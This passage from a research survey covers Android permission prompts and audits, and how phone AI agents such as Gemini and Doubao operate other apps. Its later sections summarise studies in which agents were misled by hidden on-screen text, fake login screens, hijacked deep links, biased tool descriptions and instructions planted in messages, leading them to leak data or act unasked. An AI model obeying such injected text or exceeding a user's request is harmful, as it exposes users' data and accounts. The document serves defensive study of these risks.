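Cao and colleagues also concluded that people refuse less often when an app explains why it requests a permission. The refusal rate was 7.1% after an explanation and 15.4% without one. That comparison is doubtful because the 7.1% omits refusals made before the system's prompt appears. Many apps show their own explanation with a "not now" button, and tapping it skips the prompt. The researchers found 540 such refusals in English-language messages alone, compared with 1,804 explanations that led to a decision in the system's prompt. Adding the 540 would raise the refusal rate after an explanation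 to more than a quarter, although some people may have dismissed the same message several times.

The evidence for narrower choices is more promising. Android 10 let users share their location with an app only while using it. About 11% of the participants had that version, and they chose this option for two thirds of the location permissions they granted. People also said they would have preferred to grant permission temporarily in 24% of the cases where they granted it. Android 11 added a one-time option for location, camera and microphone. Android 12 let users share an approximate location, and Android 14 let them share only selected photos.

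These options reduce how much an app can misuse or pass on, since an app that can access only five photos can leak only those five. They also address the mismatch that Wijesekera and colleagues found, because a permission that ends when the user closes the app cannot be used overnight.

### Do users know what they have allowed?

People can withdraw a permission only if they know that an app has it. In *I do (not) need that Feature!*, Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024) tested whether 132 Android users knew which permissions their apps had. Over two weeks, a study app asked them questions such as whether a certain app on their phone could currently use the camera, and compared their answers with the phone's settings.

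When an app had a permission, participants knew this 49% of the time, wrongly believed it had no access 21% of the time, and did not know the rest of the time. They did worse with permissions that an app lacked, getting 34% right. Most participants were young Europeans who had signed up for a study about permissions, so they may have known more than the average user.

Participants did change their settings. The researchers recorded 1,802 permission withdrawals and 1,064 new grants, often several within a short time. People mostly withdrew permissions for features they did not need. The system may have made some of these changes itself, because Android 11 and later versions remove permissions from apps that nobody has opened for months. But only 4% of the withdrawals on phones running those versions affected apps that participants never used during the study.

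Other research suggests that such tidying is less common elsewhere. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) found that 57.9% of users had never removed a permission they had granted. Some saw no reason to, and others did not know how or had not thought of it. Automatic removal helps these people most because they do not have to remember to do it.

Android 12 added a privacy dashboard that shows which apps have used which permissions, and an indicator that lights up when an app uses the camera or microphone. In the study by Prange and colleagues, 20 participants had Android 12. Eleven of them did not know about the dashboard, and seven had used it. Android 12 was new at the time, and 20 people are too few to say much about adoption.

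Users may also have allowed more than they remember agreeing to. Android sorts permissions into groups, and an app that has one permission in a group may later get another without a new prompt. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) investigates this on Android 16. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* surveyed 1,559 users, found several common misunderstandings about how the prompts work, and linked them to how little the system tells people.

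Users mostly make some decisions before a prompt appears. Bugiel and co-authors interviewed 19 Android users in the United States for a study published in 2026. Where people had found an app, what kind of app it was and whom they trusted all shaped how they later responded to its requests. A better-worded prompt may therefore change only part of the outcome.

Almost all of this research concerns Android. Prange and colleagues say they could not have run their study on iPhones because iOS does not let researchers observe other apps' permissions in the same way. The lack of comparable figures for iOS therefore does not show whether its prompts work better or worse than Android's.

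Since iOS 14, iPhones have shown a notice when an app reads clipboard content copied from another app, and Android 12 introduced a similar one. The notice appears when the app already has the content, so it can expose an app that reads the clipboard without a good reason but cannot protect a password the user has just copied. Other changes block access. Android 10 stopped most apps from reading the clipboard in the background, and iOS 16 began asking for permission when an app tries to paste without the user tapping "paste". It is unclear how much any of these changes reduced unwanted reading.

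### What held on an Android 17 phone

The most recent broad test of these protections dates from October 2026. Christan examined more than 30 packages from Google and the Android project on a Pixel 6a with Android 17. Christan assumed the attacker was an app on the same phone with only the permissions that Android grants automatically.

For each place where an app or the system accepts requests, Christan first worked out what protection should be there, based on specifications, Android's documentation, the sensitivity of what a permission guarded, or similar components in the same app. Christan then checked what happened, usually with a purpose-built app on the phone and otherwise by reading the code. Any difference from the expected result counted as a divergence.

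| What was tested | Evaluations | Divergences | Gaps confirmed on the phone | Protection held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities (screens) | 27 | 27 | 16 | 0 |
| Content providers | 29 | 21 | 19 | 8 |
| Broadcast receivers | 11 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Services | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Custom link schemes | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| System-wide security settings | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Components chosen as examples of good protection | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
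| Total | 120 | 97 | 54 | 23 |

Not every divergence is a vulnerability. In the 54 confirmed gaps, a component acted on a request it should have refused, though Christan did not always build a complete attack. Another 27 divergences were documented or deliberate behaviour, such as custom schemes having no owner. In 7 cases the evidence came only from reading code, 5 requests only crashed an app, and 3 components lacked a check that similar ones had, with no demonstrated effect. The last was a flaw that someone else had discovered and Google had since fixed.

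Christan chose places where gaps seemed likely, so the 97 divergences in 120 evaluations mainly reflect that choice and are not a failure rate for Android. Two of the categories were almost certain to show divergences, because no custom scheme has a verifiable owner and Christan recorded system-wide settings only if they were switched off or limited to newer apps. Counting the custom schemes as one problem and removing one duplicate and the flaw found by someone else leaves 78 divergences in 101 evaluations.

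The study was also done by one person on one phone, and it covers only software from Google and the Android project. Apps from other companies may be better or worse. The paper does not state which gaps Google has confirmed or fixed.

The study shows that the flaws from 2011 still occur in software written by the platform's own makers. The most common flaw, with 35 cases, was an open component that did something sensitive without properly checking the caller. Seven cases involved a confused deputy. For some of these cases, the only evidence was in the code.

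Apart from the components chosen as good examples, protections worked only in content providers and services. Android lets developers of both check each request. Every call to a service comes with the caller's identity, which the service can look up before it acts. A content provider can require separate permissions for reading and writing and use the strict query checks.

Screens are harder to protect. An app that opens another app's screen does not usually have to identify itself. Android 14 added a way to identify the opening app, but it normally works only if that app has agreed to share its identity, which a malicious app has no reason to do. Developers also have no ready-made check for the data in an intent, so each has to write one.

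This may explain why protection held more often in providers and services, but Christan did not run a controlled comparison, and the component types differ in many other ways, including what developers use them for. A quicker review of all 376 packages on the phone, with 3,721 exported components, found no other content providers without access controls, which is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

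The best-protected components required a permission that only apps signed with the right certificate could have, checked the caller again in their code, and accepted requests only from a fixed list of apps. Other components had a weakness because they shared code with many apps. Four apps lacked the same permission check in one place because they used the same old library, even though a newer part of those apps had the right check. Correcting the library would repair all four.

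## How do AI agents on phones act inside other apps?

Android gives an AI agent two ways to act in another app. With AppFunctions, the agent calls functions that the app's developer wrote for agents to use. With Computer Control, it looks at the app's screens, then taps and types as a person would. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says developers are "fully in control" of AppFunctions, while the phone's preinstalled assistant controls Computer Control.

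### Functions that an app offers

Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* uses the example of a note-taking app that lets agents list, create and edit notes. Saving a note takes five steps:

1. The app's developer marks the "create note" function as available to agents and describes what it does.
2. Google's tools turn the descriptions into a file inside the app, which Android indexes on the phone.
3. When the user asks the agent to save a note, the agent searches the index and chooses the function by its description.
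4. The agent fills in the title and text and asks Android to run the function.
5. Android passes the call to the note app, which creates the note and returns the result.

An agent's call to another app goes through a system service rather than directly to the app, as utzcoz (2026) explains in *Android Intelligent OS Core Modules*, an analysis of Android's source code. This lets Android check whether the agent is allowed to make the call.

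An agent's action inside another app, like an implicit intent, starts from a description of what someone wants done. But a language model chooses the recipient, and its call names one function in one app.

A caller needs one of two permissions to run another app's functions, according to Google's *AppFunctionManager*. The caller does not have to be an assistant. But in May 2026, Google still described AppFunctions as experimental and let only a limited number of apps and system agents use the whole process.

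Developers who don't want agents in their apps can choose not to offer any functions. Those who have offered one can switch it off later, and Android will then not run it.

Developers also decide how much data a function returns. In Google's example, the function for listing notes returns every note in the app, even if the agent is looking for one shopping list. This gives the agent much broader access than the temporary grant for a shared photo does.

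Some tasks involve several apps. A user might ask the agent to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients and passes them to a function in the shopping-list app. The two apps never exchange a message, because all the data goes through the agent.

### Screens that an agent operates

Computer Control needs nothing from the other app's developer. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes how a preinstalled assistant repeatedly takes screenshots of an app, works out what to do next and simulates taps, swipes and typing.

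Suppose the user asks for a ride to the airport. The assistant requests a session and lists up to six apps to operate one after another. Android allows only one active session at a time. If the assistant has not used the ride app before, the system asks the user for permission in a dialog.

Once the user agrees, Android opens the app on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software, and the assistant works there in the background. The app is as the user left it, with the same account and saved addresses. The assistant can hand control to the user for steps such as confirming the ride, and the user can also ask to take over.

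Google's *VirtualDeviceManager* sets rules for phones that support Computer Control. The assistant must have a privileged permission, be on a list of approved agents and currently be the phone's chosen assistant. It may operate an app only if the app is on a list of approved targets and not on a list of forbidden ones, and the user has explicitly agreed. Phone makers may tighten the restrictions on target apps but not loosen them.

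In the Android Open Source Project's code for Android 17, a separate system app, rather than the assistant, displays the consent dialog. This should make it harder for an assistant to skip or reword the question.

The target app's developer has much less say. Google's guide tells developers they don't need to change their apps, but it doesn't describe a way to refuse. They might be able to refuse by getting their apps onto the list of forbidden apps, but Google doesn't explain how to do that.

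| | AppFunctions | Computer Control |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Apps with permission to run other apps' functions | The phone's current assistant, if preinstalled and approved |
| What the other app's developer has to do | Write and declare the functions | Nothing |
| What the agent receives | Whatever the function returns | Screenshots of the app |
| How the developer can refuse | Offer no functions, or switch them off | Google documents no method |

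### Asking once for each task

A user who gives an agent access to an app may want that access to end when the task is done. Google added a way to do this, called the interaction session, in version 37.2 of Android's programming interface, which updates the version for Android 17.

According to Google's *AppInteractionSession* documentation, an agent can open a session when the user starts a task and link all the task's actions to it. The user doesn't have to agree again if the agent needs the same app more than once during the session. The session ends when the agent closes it or when it reaches a maximum lifetime, which the documentation doesn't specify.

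To create a session, the agent lists the apps it needs to use. If the user must consent, Android gives the agent a token that opens the consent screen, according to Google's *AppInteractionManager*. The user's consent therefore seems to cover whole apps for the length of the session, not particular actions in them.

Some agents get lasting access without asking the user. An app can declare that it supports "runtime user control" when it calls functions. If it doesn't, Android gives the caller "always allow" access at installation so that existing software keeps working. The documentation doesn't make clear whether the calling agent or the app being called makes this declaration, but the wording suggests it is the agent.

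On that reading, the exemption applies to the software that the protection is meant to restrict. Christan found a similar loophole for calling apps that declared an older Android version. The exemption for agents is harder to abuse, because a caller still needs permission to run any functions. Google plans to ignore the declaration in a future release, presumably so that every agent has to ask.

Until then, users can restrict or block an agent's access in the settings. Version 37.2 includes screens that show which apps an agent may access and which agents may access an app. Users can also change one agent's access to one app.

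Android 17 can also record why an agent contacted an app. Google's *AppInteractionAttribution* lists three possible reasons: a user request, a task the user scheduled, or something else, which the record must describe. The record can link to the original conversation, and the privacy settings can show the user all of this.

These labels identify what started a task, which may not explain each action that followed. If a user asks an agent to deal with the day's email and one of the messages leads the agent to open a shopping app, the label "user query" is still correct. The agent also appears to supply the label itself, and Google's documentation does not mention any check that the label is true.

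### Gemini on people's phones

Google's assistant, Gemini, has operated other apps through Computer Control since March 2026. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that the feature started with six apps for rides, food and coffee on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones and later came to Google's Pixel 10. In July, Google said it supported more than 40 apps. In November, Google extended the feature to the UK, India and Japan, and Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop* that Gemini could now also handle tasks such as restaurant reservations on the Pixel 10.

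Google had named only a few of the supported apps, but Siddiqui found the full list on several phones. On 12 November it contained 114 apps on the stable version of Android 17, eight more than two days earlier. The list on a test version of Android had another 20.

Each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so a fake app that copies a listed app's name does not qualify. Link verification also compares certificates, but Google, not each app's developer, maintains this list.

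Some of the listed apps, including Microsoft Word and Outlook, did not yet work with Gemini. It is also unclear how many of the apps' developers agreed to take part. Google's *The Intelligent OS* mentions working with "a small set of app developers", which may not include the developers of every listed app.

Gemini connects directly to some apps, including Google's own and Spotify, and uses these connections instead of operating the apps through the screen when possible. The connections have a separate setting, so turning off screen automation does not turn them off.

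### Google's promises and two journalists' tests

In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google promises that Gemini starts a task only when the user tells it to and can reach only the apps the user has allowed.

Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* says that Gemini may pause and ask the user to take over for passwords, payment details and final transactions. Gemini is also meant to ask before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. The page warns about prompt injection and lists buying something without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes. It also makes the user responsible for whatever Gemini does, including unexpected purchases, so Google clearly does not regard the pauses as a guarantee against mistakes.

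Two journalists' tests matched the description fairly well. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) asked Gemini to compare Uber fares, add groceries to a basket and repeat an old coffee order. A permission pop-up appeared in each app, and Gemini left the payment to Singh. Siddiqui used Gemini to order food on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, and it also stopped before paying.

These were a few ordinary purchases, so they show that the handover happens in normal use but not how often it fails. Neither journalist reported testing what Gemini does when an app shows it malicious instructions.

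The handover also seems to depend on the model's judgement, unlike the list of approved apps. Google's guide to Computer Control describes the handover as something the assistant *can* do, and does not mention Android recognising a payment screen and stopping the assistant there.

The help page also describes a setting with three choices: always allow screen automation, ask every time or don't allow it. 9to5Google had seen these choices in a beta of Android 16, with "ask every time" as the default. Singh could not find a setting to switch the feature on, even though the phone had the latest update. Singh could still refuse through the pop-ups, but a user who agreed once and later changed their mind might not know where to withdraw permission.

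While Gemini works, users can watch its progress, and a notification they cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen. Google also announced a history of which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. From that history, a user could learn that Gemini had opened a ride app, but perhaps not what it had read or tapped there.

The history was not available on 31 August. That day, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* that a beta version had a new "Agents" page in its privacy settings. The page was meant to list agents that can access information or take actions in apps, but it was still empty.

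### Apple and Microsoft

App Intents, which Apple introduced in 2022, is the iPhone counterpart to AppFunctions. Developers declare actions their apps can perform and the information each action needs. Users can then run these actions through Siri, the Shortcuts app or the phone's search. As with AppFunctions, the developer chooses which actions to offer, and the app's own code carries them out.

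In 2024, Apple announced a more capable Siri that would understand what was on the screen, draw on the user's personal information and act inside apps. *豆包把Agent手机从演示做成了日常* (奇点湃, 2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, says Apple had still not fully delivered these abilities by 18 September 2026. The column mentions Apple only in passing and describes no test of Siri, so it is weak evidence about what exactly was missing.

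Microsoft has tried both approaches on Windows. App Actions, introduced in 2025, let an app register functions that other software can call. Late that year, Microsoft began testing agent workspace, in which an agent works in its own desktop session under a separate user account. The feature was off by default. The separate account lets Windows limit the agent's access to files without changing the user's own access, much as Android uses Linux accounts to keep apps apart.

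### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, built an assistant that operated apps without their makers' cooperation. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153 with a preview of the assistant, Doubao, and sold the phone only to developers and people in the industry. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reported that the phone gave Doubao a permission normally reserved for system components, which let it simulate the user's taps in any app.

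The next day, WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, logged out some people who had used Doubao to operate it, according to 符 (2026), in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”*. On 3 December ByteDance stopped Doubao from operating WeChat. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had done nothing in particular and that existing security checks might have been responsible. Users also had trouble logging in to the shopping app Taobao, and some banking apps displayed warnings. On 5 December ByteDance announced restrictions on what Doubao could do in finance apps, games and apps that pay people for using them.

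One explanation is that the apps' defences worked as intended. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) describes how Doubao imitated human taps closely enough to operate the apps, but in ways that set off their security controls.

The app makers also had commercial reasons to keep Doubao out. In SMU's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall*, the computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham warned that agents could reduce apps' advertising income because people would spend less time in the apps. He was also surprised that ZTE had granted such deep access without the app developers' consent. An industry source quoted in 数智前线's *微信AI，能避开豆包手机的窘境吗？* (2026) thought many large companies had cited security but also feared losing control of their users' traffic. KFC, the retailer JD.com and the search company Baidu had not blocked Doubao.

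According to the article, Chinese phone makers' own assistants have similar system permissions but have used them more cautiously. The reaction to Doubao therefore does not show that Doubao was less secure than those assistants.

### Letting apps refuse

ByteDance released a consumer version of Doubao on 14 September 2026, together with a protocol for app developers. Developers can use it to refuse all screen automation or to separately forbid screenshots, simulated input or changes to content, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). Google's guide to Computer Control describes no such choices for developers.

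For the first 30 days, Doubao would operate only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose developers had agreed. *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, describes a 16 September test of the first phone with the new version. The reporter could not get Doubao to post, order food or shop in WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan or Taobao.

After the 30 days, Doubao could begin to operate apps whose developers had not replied, depending on how risky ByteDance considered each app. It would still not operate apps whose developers had refused. A refusal probably still works only if ByteDance respects it, because ByteDance runs both the protocol and the assistant.

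By mid-October, 155 apps had refused, as 符 reported. Tencent owned 66 of them and Alibaba, which runs Taobao, owned 23. Neither company explained its decision, but both were building AI services that compete with Doubao.

Tencent's alternative gives developers a bigger role. WeChat contains millions of small programs from other companies, and its own AI assistant can use one of them only if both the user and the developer agree. When a user orders a coffee, the assistant selects the product, but the user has to confirm the order and pay. This resembles AppFunctions more than screen automation, except that Tencent sets the rules instead of the maker of the operating system.

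### Agents from other developers

Third-party agents cannot normally get privileged permissions. *ActReal* gives the research prototypes AutoDroid, AppAgent and Mobile-Agent as examples of such agents. They mainly use either Android's debugging tool, which lets developers control a phone from a computer, or its accessibility services, which help people with disabilities read the screen and operate apps.

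Neither accessibility services nor the debugging tool has Computer Control's list of approved apps or its limit of six apps per session. Turning on an accessibility service for an agent generally lets the agent read and operate whichever app is on the screen. The debugging tool gives broad control of the phone once the user enables developer settings and approves the computer.

Researchers have attacked such agents, for example in *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026). Attacks that exploit the debugging or accessibility interface may not work on Gemini, which uses neither for screen automation. Attacks that use misleading on-screen text are harder to rule out, because Gemini, like those agents, reads the screen to decide what to tap.

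## Can messages to and from an AI agent be intercepted or forged?

An agent can go wrong if another app receives what it types, if the screen it reads misleads it, or if it picks the wrong app for a task. Researchers have demonstrated versions of all three in tests. When another app intercepts typed text, the cause is the error that Chin and colleagues described in 2011, and the same remedies work. A misleading screen resembles a forged message, but often has no sender for the agent to check. Choosing an app resembles the way Android finds a recipient for an implicit intent, except that a language model compares descriptions, while Android applies a fixed rule.

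### Typed text that other apps could receive

For *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, researchers tested five open-source frameworks for third-party agents that control a phone from a computer.

When one of these agents fills in a form, the text has to get from the computer into an app on the phone. Three of the frameworks broadcast it to a keyboard app, one for all text and two only for characters outside the basic English set. No permission protected the broadcasts, so any app on the phone could register to receive them without asking the user. The keyboard app still got the text, so the task continued and the user saw nothing unusual.

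The researchers asked each agent to create a calendar entry containing a person's name and an account number. Their listening app captured sensitive text in 20 of 20 trials with each of the three frameworks that broadcast text. The other two frameworks typed directly through the debugging tool and were unaffected. The researchers included non-English characters in the name so that the two frameworks that mixed methods would broadcast it. With plain English text, those two would probably have leaked nothing this way.

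The bus app from 2011 made the same mistake when it broadcast arrival times to its own components. The remedy is also the same. The researchers recommend that the sender either name the recipient or require it to hold a signature permission. A tool like ComDroid might miss the agent's flaw, though, because the code that sends the broadcast runs on a computer rather than in a phone app. The agent's leak can also be more serious, since an agent types into whatever apps the user's tasks require.

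Fixing the broadcasts would not be enough to protect these agents, because the researchers found other ways to read or change data sent between the phone and the computer.

| What the malicious app did | What it needed | Frameworks affected | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received text that the agent broadcast | No permission | 3 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Read text as the agent entered it | Accessibility access, which the user has to switch on | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
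| Changed a screenshot before the agent read it | Access to shared storage | 4 of 5 | 19 or 20 of 20 |

An app with accessibility access can also read what a person types, so agents did not create that problem. Altering the screenshots is closer to forging a message. Four frameworks saved each screenshot in shared storage before copying it to the computer, which gave another app time to alter it. The fifth sent the image straight to the computer, so there was no file to alter.

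These results show the attacks are possible but don't measure how often they happen. The researchers assumed the user had already installed a malicious app, and they used two phones, one with Android 14 and one with Android 15. They did not test OS-level agents. The projects offered no private channel for reporting security flaws, so the researchers used public contacts. They said they would add any fixes to later versions of the paper.

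AppFunctions should avoid the broadcast problem because the system passes each call to one named app. An ordinary app should also find it hard to forge a call, because Google's *android.app.appfunctions* describes the callers as trusted apps with system privileges. No published study appears to have tried to intercept or forge these calls.

### Links that assistants open

An agent with system privileges can still send a message to the wrong app. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five research frameworks and four commercial agents. The commercial agents, which they did not name, included phone makers' own assistants and third-party apps.

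All four commercial agents used deep links to open particular places in apps. The researchers built an app that claimed the same custom schemes as two popular apps, and it received the links from all four agents. One link contained a search for food, and the other contained the start and destination of a journey, which could reveal where the user lives and works. The research frameworks did not open apps this way, so the attack did not affect them.

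Researchers had already shown this hijacking of custom schemes on iOS in 2015 and on Android in 2017. An agent can make it worse, because it puts details of the user's request into the link and may not notice that the wrong app has opened. In the tests, agents kept working after the redirection. Verified web links would prevent this. So would checking the receiving app's signing certificate, which Google's list of apps for Gemini makes possible.

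The commercial agents also opened fake apps that had the same internal names as real ones. That result is less worrying because the researchers had first replaced the real apps with the fakes.

Three of the four commercial agents also wrote private information to the phone's log. The researchers recovered several rounds of the user's instructions from one agent's log entries. However, they read the log through the debugging tool, and newer versions of Android stop ordinary apps from reading it.

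### Screens that mislead the agent

An agent that operates an app has to rely on what the app displays, much as an app relies on the contents of an incoming message. In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined whether a dishonest developer could exploit this. They added misleading text and an extra button to 13 open-source apps. Some of the text was on the screen but hard for people to notice, and some was in the descriptions that apps provide for screen readers. The text did not vary with the user's request.

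The researchers tested five agents with three language models on 546 tasks. They counted an agent as misled if it pressed the extra button within five steps in at least two of three attempts. On average, agents were misled in 67.2% of the tasks. For the one agent that relied only on screenshots, the figure ranged from 56% to 84%, depending on the model and the kind of task.

Li and colleagues also showed screenshots of a modified app to 186 people and had nine others use one on their own phones. None of the 195 noticed the faint text by themselves. Of those who looked at screenshots, 37% could not see it even after being told where to look. Someone supervising an agent might therefore see the agent press an odd button without knowing why.

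One model did worse when it reasoned more, pressing the button in 43% of ordinary tasks at the lowest reasoning setting and 79% at the highest. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons for longer may keep returning to the misleading text and treating it as evidence.

The extra button did nothing harmful. The main tests used small or older models, so the 67.2% may not apply to the strongest ones. Some evidence suggests that stronger models resist better. Ahn and Lee (2026), in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, placed instructions in content that an agent had to read. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, chose the attacker's target in 22 of 36 trials. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three other commercial models never did in 49 to 59 trials each. The models did not all face the same wording, so these results can't be used to rank them.

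Other tests also gave mixed results. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* reports that six models read very faint text in at least 18 of 20 trials, but it did not measure whether they obeyed the text. Misleading instructions that Wu and colleagues displayed over other apps failed against three of the four commercial agents. The fourth followed them in 8 of 10 trials when it relied on screenshots, and in none when it read the screen's underlying structure.

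Wu and colleagues thought the commercial agents did better because they relied more on fixed rules and less on a language model's reasoning. That advantage may not last, because Google's guide to Computer Control describes an assistant that works out each step from a new screenshot, which is closer to how the research frameworks work.

### Why checking the sender is not enough

Checking the sender protects apps from forged intents, and it would also help an agent when another app covers the screen. In one test for *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, a malicious app covered a messaging app with an imitation of its login page. All five agents entered the user's password into the imitation in all 20 trials. The imitation belonged to a different app, so an agent could have detected it by checking which app was in front. The screenshot alone was not enough, because Android gives third-party agents no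 trusted mark that distinguishes a genuine screen from a copy.

This check would not have detected the text Li and colleagues added, because that text was part of the app the agent was supposed to use. It also would not help with a stranger's message in a genuine email app. One screen can contain words written by the developer, other users and advertisers, and a screenshot does not record who wrote what.

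Some agents read a structured description of the screen that Android provides for accessibility. It contains more information than a screenshot, but Ahn and Lee found that it can omit the addresses of web pages shown inside an app. They displayed a web page in an app, with a second page from a different address embedded in it. Android's description identified the app but not the address of either page, although the browser component inside the app had both. They got the same result on an unmodified copy of Android 16. They tested only simple pages and two versions of the browser component, so the description may include the addresses in other cases.

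Even a reliable label for every piece of text would leave a further question. Ahn and Lee express this as two conditions that an action has to meet:

Allow(action) = SourceEligible(action) ∧ TaskAuthorized(action)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the data must come from an acceptable source and the user must have authorised this action. For example, an agent should not send a photo to someone the user never mentioned, even if the photo came from an approved website. An app that receives a low-battery announcement needs little more than proof that the system sent it, but an agent has to judge, for each action, whether the text it has read should influence what it does.

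AppFunctions does not solve this problem. Android identifies the agent that makes a call, but not where the agent got the call's contents. A message the user dictated and one the agent copied from an advertisement both reach the receiving app as calls from the same agent.

Computer Control might reduce the risk from imitation screens, because it opens the app on a separate virtual display that other apps may be unable to cover. Nobody appears to have tested this. Misleading text inside the app would still reach the assistant.

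### Choosing an app by its description

To find a tool (a function it can call), an agent compares the user's request with developers' descriptions of their tools, much as Android compares an implicit intent with apps' filters. In both cases, the developer of a malicious app can describe it as suitable for the task.

| | Implicit intent | Agent choosing a tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer supplies | Actions, data types and categories | A name and a description in ordinary language |
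| What makes the choice | A fixed rule, then the user if several apps match | A language model |
| What can affect the result | Matching filters and the user's defaults | Wording, order and anything else the model reads |

An intent filter can make an app a candidate to receive a message, but a tool's description also lets the developer argue that the tool is better than the others. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) considers an attacker who publishes a malicious tool and tries to make agents prefer it to legitimate ones. This attack is the closest counterpart to intent hijacking, and the user may never see a list of alternatives.

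Models also choose the wrong app when nobody is trying to mislead them. *AppSelectBench* (2025) tested how well models match requests to more than 100 desktop apps. In most of their errors, they picked an app from the wrong category.

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a tool's description matters by giving models pairs of tools that worked identically and editing the description of one. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had seven models choose among five real services that could all do the job, and rotated the order of the list. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) compared pairs of listings that differed only in praise, a checkable specification or their order, and fixed the main analysis before collecting the data.

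| Study | Models | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B | A tool with one added sentence of praise and encouragement to use it, against the same tool without it | The models used it 7.5 and 7.8 times as often |
| Faghih and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B | Two identical tools | The models used the first in 80% and 77% of cases, and the second in 14% and 0% |
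| Blankenstein and colleagues | Seven, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Five equivalent tools, against equal use of each | Bias scores from 0.25 to 0.38 |
| Wang | GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini | A tool with four kinds of praise, against the same tool without praise | Its share of choices rose by 44 and 43 percentage points |
| Wang | GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini | Two identical listings | The first got 72 points more than the second |

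The bias score needs some explanation. For each group of five tools, Blankenstein and colleagues measured how far a model's choices were from an even split:

bias = ½ × Σ |share of choices − 1/5|

They did this once for the tools and once for the positions in the list, then averaged the two results. A model that always picked the same tool would get 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions, which averages to 0.4. A model that always picked the first tool in the list would also average 0.4, so scores from 0.25 to 0.38 are large.

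The best predictor of which tool a model chose was how closely the tool's description matched the request. Matching descriptions to requests is a sensible way to choose among tools that do different things, but here all five could do the job. A developer can therefore gain an advantage without making false claims, by anticipating how people phrase their requests.

A biased choice between equally good tools harms the competing developers more than the user. Wang also tested pairs in which the praised tool could not do the job. When the tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it. When its numeric limit was too low, praise raised how often GPT-5.4-nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 0% to 21%. In one task, the user had a 300 MB file and the tool accepted only 5 MB. GPT-5.4-nano chose that tool 50% of the time without praise and 80% with it.

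Wang separated these two kinds of limit only after seeing the data, and calls the main results provisional until people have finished rating the phrases. Both models are also small. Wang's earlier, less controlled experiments suggest that the direction of a bias can depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the second of two neutral listings, while the other models tended to choose the first.

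### No comparable test on phones

No published experiment appears to have tested whether descriptions bias an agent's choices in AppFunctions or App Intents. Ahn and Lee made real AppFunctions calls with an experimental chat app on a modified version of Android, but they tested misleading content that the agent had read, not competing descriptions.

Both systems leave the choice to a model. Google says developers using AppFunctions can also supply general guidance on how agents should use their app, which gives them another way to influence the choice. Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, explains that an app's action becomes a tool for Siri if it follows one of Apple's schemas, which define common actions such as deleting a photo. The Siri model then chooses which action to call, and Apple warns that attackers could exploit this through prompt injection.

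The bias may be weaker on a phone than in these experiments. The user has to install an app before the agent can choose it, and often has only one suitable app or asks for one by name. Apple's schemas may also reduce the influence of wording, because they sort actions into known types. In Wang's tests, where a tool's limit was a number, replacing prose and sales text with separate fields for each tool's capabilities and limits raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%.

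Google expects agents to consider online tools alongside the functions of installed apps, so an app could compete with tools that the user never installed and no app store reviewed.

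## Can an AI agent be made to misuse its permissions or leak data between apps?

In tests, researchers have made agents misuse their permissions and leak data between apps. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used a message to make Google's assistant Gemini stream video from an Android phone without the user asking. In *Who Asked for My Data?*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built malicious apps that obtained other apps' data through agents in 94% of trials. Agents also share more data than a task needs when nobody is attacking them. None of these studies shows how often this happens to ordinary users.

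### A request inside a message

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's messages. One of them, from a stranger, asks the reader to add a Friday club meeting to the calendar. The agent can add calendar entries, so it may add the meeting as well as write the summary. The entry is harmless, but a stranger with no access to the calendar would have changed it through the agent.

| Step | Whose authority makes it possible | What the phone or the app can check |
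|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the messages | The user's, given to the agent for the summary | That the agent may use the messaging app |
| The agent reads the stranger's request | Nobody's, because the stranger may send messages but not use the calendar | Nothing, because the request is only text |
| The agent calls the calendar app | The agent's access to the calendar | That the agent may call this app |
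| The calendar app adds the entry | The app's access to its own data | That the call came from an authorised agent |

The calendar app cannot verify that the user wanted the entry.

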